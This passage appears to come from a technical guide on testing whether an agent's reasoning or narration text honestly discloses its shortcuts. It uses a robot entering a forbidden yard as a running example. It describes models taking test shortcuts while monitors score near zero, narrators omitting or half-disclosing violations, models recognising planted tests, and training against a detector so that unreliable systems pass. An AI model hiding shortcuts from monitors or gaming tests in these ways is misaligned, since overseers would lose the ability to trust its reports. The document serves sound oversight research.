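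The true figure could be anywhere between the two. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses the upper one to score such tests. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, training raised a score based on the upper figure by 12.45 points and lowered the matching score based on the lower figure by 6.22. A builder can make the two figures equal by planting a shortcut that the planner could not otherwise take, such as a fence hole that exists only in the simulated test. Both formulas then give 60%.

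### Before and after training

Suppose the narrations mention 270 of 300 known crossings before a training stage and 180 of 300 after it. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n episodes is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

so disclosure fell from 90% ± 3.4 points to 60% ± 5.5 points. The fall is 30 points, with a margin of 6.5, which is far too large to put down to chance. A fall from 90% to 85% would be less clear, because its margin of 5.3 points is larger than the fall. With 800 crossings in each measurement, that margin would shrink to 3.2.

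These margins assume that the episodes are independent. Three hundred crossings through one gate on one simulated afternoon provide much less information than 300 varied ones. Trinh and colleagues ran 600 robot-arm episodes in each condition but treated the ten tasks, rather than the episodes, as their observations. They also wrote down their predictions before the decisive run. They expected the correct reasoning text to bring the success rate within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short, far outside the predicted range.

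If the planner also learned during the stage, its crossings may have changed. The builder should also give the new narrator the old plan logs. If the narrator still mentions 90% of the old crossings but only 60% of the new ones, the planner has probably moved to crossings that the narrator describes badly.

Comparing the run with a text score to the run without one shows how much of the fall in disclosure the score caused. Google used a comparison run in the same way for its language model. Suppose both runs start from the same weights, and disclosure ends at 60% with the score and 85% without it. The difference is 25 points, with a margin of error of 6.9 points. Ordinary training or chance would account for the other five points of the 30-point fall.

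### Reading the three rates together

The table shows invented results for 1,000 trips. In every row except the fifth, the monitor flags each mention of the yard and nothing else.

| | Shortcut rate | Disclosure rate | Flag rate | Unmentioned crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% | 20 |
| The narrator mentions fewer crossings | 20% | 60% | 12% | 80 |
| The planner crosses less often | 13.3% | 90% | 12% | 13 |
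| Both change | 15% | 80% | 12% | 30 |
| The monitor misses more mentions | 20% | 90% | 12% | 20 |
| More crossings, fewer mentions | 30% | 60% | 18% | 120 |

The flag rate falls to 12% in four of these rows, but only one of them is clearly good news. If the flag rate falls but the shortcut rate doesn't, the robot has not improved, and the disclosure rate shows whether to examine the narrator or the monitor. In the fourth row, the robot crosses less often but makes more unmentioned crossings, so the builder should count those directly. In the last row, the flag rate is the same as before training, even though unmentioned crossings have risen sixfold.

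A rising flag rate can be a good sign, because flags should increase if training makes the narrator more informative while the planner stays the same.

### When only the random seed differs

In Zhou and Tao's programming experiments, the model could see one test for each problem, and the researchers hid the others. They counted a program as a shortcut if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, so the count did not depend on the reasoning text.

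Two monitors scored how early the model settled on its answer by cutting its reasoning short, making it answer at once, and checking how often that answer matched its final one. One monitor made five cuts at different points, while the other made a single cut a quarter of the way through. Each monitor was used in three of the six runs described earlier, and those three differed only in their random seed.

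| Monitor | Seed | Median score after training | Responses with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 93.8% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88.3% |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% |

The average scores were no better guide. Among the one-cut runs, the model that took the most shortcuts had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two. Testing too early can also mislead. One of the five-cut runs did not meet the researchers' definition of sustained shortcut-taking until step 96 of 120, so a test at step 80 might have grouped it with the better runs. The better runs still took shortcuts, and longer training might have changed them too.

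A third monitor, the activation probe, failed because of where the software applied it. It had distinguished shortcuts from other responses moderately well when the researchers applied it at the end of each program. During training, however, the software applied it after a fixed question and answer about truthfulness, where its score was practically zero from the first step. All three models ended up taking shortcuts in more than 95% of responses. Before trusting a low flag rate, the builder should therefore give the live monitor some narrations that openly mention the yard and confirm that it flags them.

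Three runs can show that two outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. Having so few runs also limits the comparison in step 4. Suppose every run with a text score hides its crossings and every run without one reports them. With three runs of each kind, chance alone would produce such a clean split, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. With four of each, it would do so about 3% of the time. Testing more trips from the same runs does not help, because it only measures those runs more precisely.

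### Replacing the text

In a text-first agent, the builder can overwrite the text before the planner reads it and check whether the route changes to match. The test needs controls, because a planner may react to any unfamiliar input. Putting the agent's own text back should change nothing, and a paraphrase should change little. Substituting nonsense of the same length shows how much of the effect is unrelated to meaning.

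Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, show why those controls matter. They tested ORION, a driving model whose text and speed agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. They took a passage that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout another drive. On average, this shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 meters. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 meters, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 meters. The inserted text changed the model's plan, but apparently not because of what it meant.

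Alpamayo-1.5's text and speed agreed less often, but the model did respond to what the text meant. Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it plan to cover less distance, and text calling for acceleration made it plan to cover more. After 5.9 seconds of driving with false text about a car, it was about 20 meters behind where it would normally have been. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because the simulated images were unlike the model's training data.

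Manalu and colleagues also found that how often a model's path agrees with its text doesn't show how much the path relies on the text's meaning. AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text had stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but deleting the text moved the path more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. A builder therefore has to test both agreement and reliance.

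The result also depends on what other information the planner has. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA in 100 simulated robot-arm episodes. The model succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences could all be due to chance. Karnik and colleagues had left the instruction intact. Correct text did help the same kind of model in Trinh and colleagues' test, where the instruction was wrong and the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. The builder should replace the text both on ordinary trips and on trips where the planner can get a necessary fact only from the text.

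Correcting the text helped more in driving. When Karnik and colleagues steered Alpamayo-1.5 toward more accurate reasoning, its collision rate in difficult scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. But when a model relies on its text, bad text can cause harm, so these effects should be tested in simulation. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, continually inserting text saying the road was clear made the same model hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials, although it always stopped for a car blocking the lane.

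The planner's preference before it reads the text also matters. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another. On average, the models gave the action that went with the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the original action. The text had less influence when a model already strongly preferred an action. The robot's test should therefore include both trips where the two routes score almost the same and trips where one is clearly ahead.

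Training one agent with reasoning text and another without it tests whether good plans require the text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning barely changed driving plans, while removing information about the vehicle's state and route changed them a lot. This is evidence that the text isn't required, but as Manalu and colleagues point out, it can't show whether a particular trained model relies on the text it writes.

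### Replacing the plan

To test a text-after narrator, the builder does the opposite, keeping the scene and the order the same and changing the plan given to the narrator. For each of 200 scenes, the builder could prepare one log in which the planner chooses the yard and another in which it chooses the ring road. The narrator passes a scene only if it names the right route both times. A narrator that always writes "took the ring road" would get half of the narrations right but pass no scenes.

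Both routes should be possible in the scene, because a confused narration proves little if the log shows the robot going through a wall. For a narrator that reads the planner's internal state, the builder can run the planner twice in the same scene, with a different weight on speed each time, and give the narrator the states from those runs.

A harder version keeps the action the same and changes the reason for it. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to play the survival game Crafter. They rewarded one for progress toward diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalized the third for attacking monsters. Two of the agents sometimes took the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so an accurate explanation of one would be wrong for the other. The builder of the delivery robot could compare a planner that saves time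 with one that saves battery power on trips where both choose the yard. If the narrator says in both cases that the yard is quicker, its explanations probably don't track the planner's reasons.

If the planner and narrator share weights, the builder can't replace the plan without also changing the representation that produces the text. The builder can instead copy part of the internal state from a yard trip into a ring-road trip and see whether both the route and the text change. If only the route changes, the text apparently doesn't depend on that part of the state. This is weaker evidence than replacing the plan alone would give, because the mixed state may never occur in normal use.

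### Changing the scene

The builder can also change one feature of the scene and run the whole agent again, which works for every arrangement.

| Action | Text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The text may track the plan, or both may react to the scene separately |
| Changes | Stays the same | The text leaves out something that affected the plan |
| Stays the same | Gives a new reason or route | The text describes the scene better than the plan |
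| Stays the same | Stays the same | The feature didn't matter, or the change was too small |

Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that each model's text had named as important, such as a stopped truck. They discarded edits that left obvious traces, such as the glare of a taillight. The new text consistently no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but the path stayed about the same. The altered scenes used to test the Pinocchio model showed the opposite failure, in which the path responded to hazards that the text did not adequately report.

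When the text and the plan change together, the builder still has to replace one of them to find out whether they are connected. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that ORION's text and actions agreed because each responded independently to the same images.

### Checks while the agent runs

Some checks can run on every decision. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, each time the robot model wrote a plan, the system sampled ten possible action sequences and simulated the result of each. GPT-4o judged from the starting image and the predicted final image whether a sequence would fulfill the plan. The robot carried out the first sequence that passed.

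This method raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97% without retraining the model. On new combinations of tasks, it improved on earlier methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the camera position and background, success was only 45%, though still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

The researchers could predict results accurately because they had copies of the simulated environment. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. GPT-4o could also misjudge small contacts between the gripper and an object, and if all ten sequences were bad, the chosen one would be bad too.

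The check also hides from the builder some of the mismatch it corrects. If the eighth candidate is the first to fit the text, the log should record the seven failures, because they show how loosely the planner follows the text. If the text says "take the yard", the check will search for a route through the yard.

Kim, Mun and colleagues built Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), a method that checks a draft explanation and edits its text. FAX splits the draft into separate claims and looks at the evidence for each. For claims without reliable support, it runs up to three tests that edit the game's state and check what the agent would do. To test the claim that the agent made a pickaxe because it wanted iron, for example, FAX can remove the iron. If the agent would still make the pickaxe, FAX removes or rewrites the claim. It leaves out claims it can't settle or states them with uncertainty.

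The researchers tested each explanation by having a language model use it to predict the agent's action in five edited situations, then running the agent to see what it did. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the language model writing the explanation reflected on its draft without testing the claims, 18% were correct. The explanations written by language models all scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, so fluency gave almost no indication of which ones were accurate.

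FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without verification. The researchers didn't test whether FAX helps people predict the agent. They derived the test situations from each explanation's claims, so the tests could be easier for an explanation that made only simple claims.

The researchers also found that a language model could score well on three familiar datasets, including one on credit decisions, without access to the system it was explaining. It scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70, apparently by guessing what a sensible classifier would do. Its score fell after the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained the classifier. The robot's test should therefore include planners that do something a sensible observer wouldn't expect.

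FAX can test only what the draft contains. A draft that reads only "Parcel delivered in six minutes" would pass even though it doesn't mention the yard. The builder should measure the disclosure rate on the text that the staff read, after any editing.

### What can still go unnoticed

If the robot never blocks a fire exit in 300 independent test trips, it could still block one on as many as about 1% of trips (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of trips). Planting shortcuts helps only with the shortcuts somebody has thought of, and the interventions likewise test only the text, plan or feature somebody chose.

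Planted trips may also differ from real ones in ways the agent can detect. The images may be too clean, or the order numbers may follow a pattern. Training could teach the narrator to mention the yard when the images look simulated, and the narrator would not need the silent test recognition that Anthropic found in a language model. The builder can compare the planted trips with crossings that appear in the position record during ordinary service. If the narrator discloses the crossing on 90% of planted trips and 60% of ordinary ones, the staff should plan around 60%.

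True but incomplete accounts are the hardest to catch. "Continued east past the warehouse" correctly describes a robot's trip through the yard but omits that the area is closed. This narration can pass the plan-replacement test because it can change to "followed the ring road" when the plan changes. It may also be the text that steers the planner. Before counting a narration as disclosure, the builder can require it to say that the robot entered the yard and that robots may not go there.

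### Keeping the test out of training

When a narrator fails the test, the easiest responses are to train it on the failures until it passes or to install the checkpoint with the best disclosure rate. Both gradually make the test useless. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* starts from a scenario in which 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned AI, but the developer has a fairly good test for misalignment.

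Suppose that only 10% of training methods produce a narrator that reports shortcuts reliably, and that the test passes 90% of reliable narrators and 10% of unreliable ones. Out of 1,000 methods, 90 reliable and 90 unreliable narrators would pass, so passing raises the chance that a narrator is reliable from 10% to 50%. If the builder discards each failure and tries an unrelated method, the chance is still 50%, however many attempts it takes to get a pass.

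Now suppose the engineers adjust the failed narrators until half of the unreliable ones pass. A narrator that passes then has only a 90/(90 + 450) = 17% chance of being reliable. If training on the test result lets unreliable narrators pass as often as reliable ones, the chance falls to 10%, the same as before the test.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also inflates the measured disclosure rate. If 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 90%, and the builder measures each on a separate set of 300 crossings, the best will typically score about 93% by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new crossings would correct that error. But if it has learned to recognize planted trips, new trips built in the same way would not reveal this.

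A reply to that post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should train on some measures of alignment and hold others back, and that what they leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterward. The builder can train the narrator on plan logs and use one set of planted trips to choose a checkpoint. A second, sealed set should have different gates, other kinds of shortcut, and human judges who took no part in the training. The builder should use it only once, to decide whether to install the finished agent. If the agent fails, the builder should look for the cause, such as a judge that still reads the narration, and write new sealed episodes before testing again.
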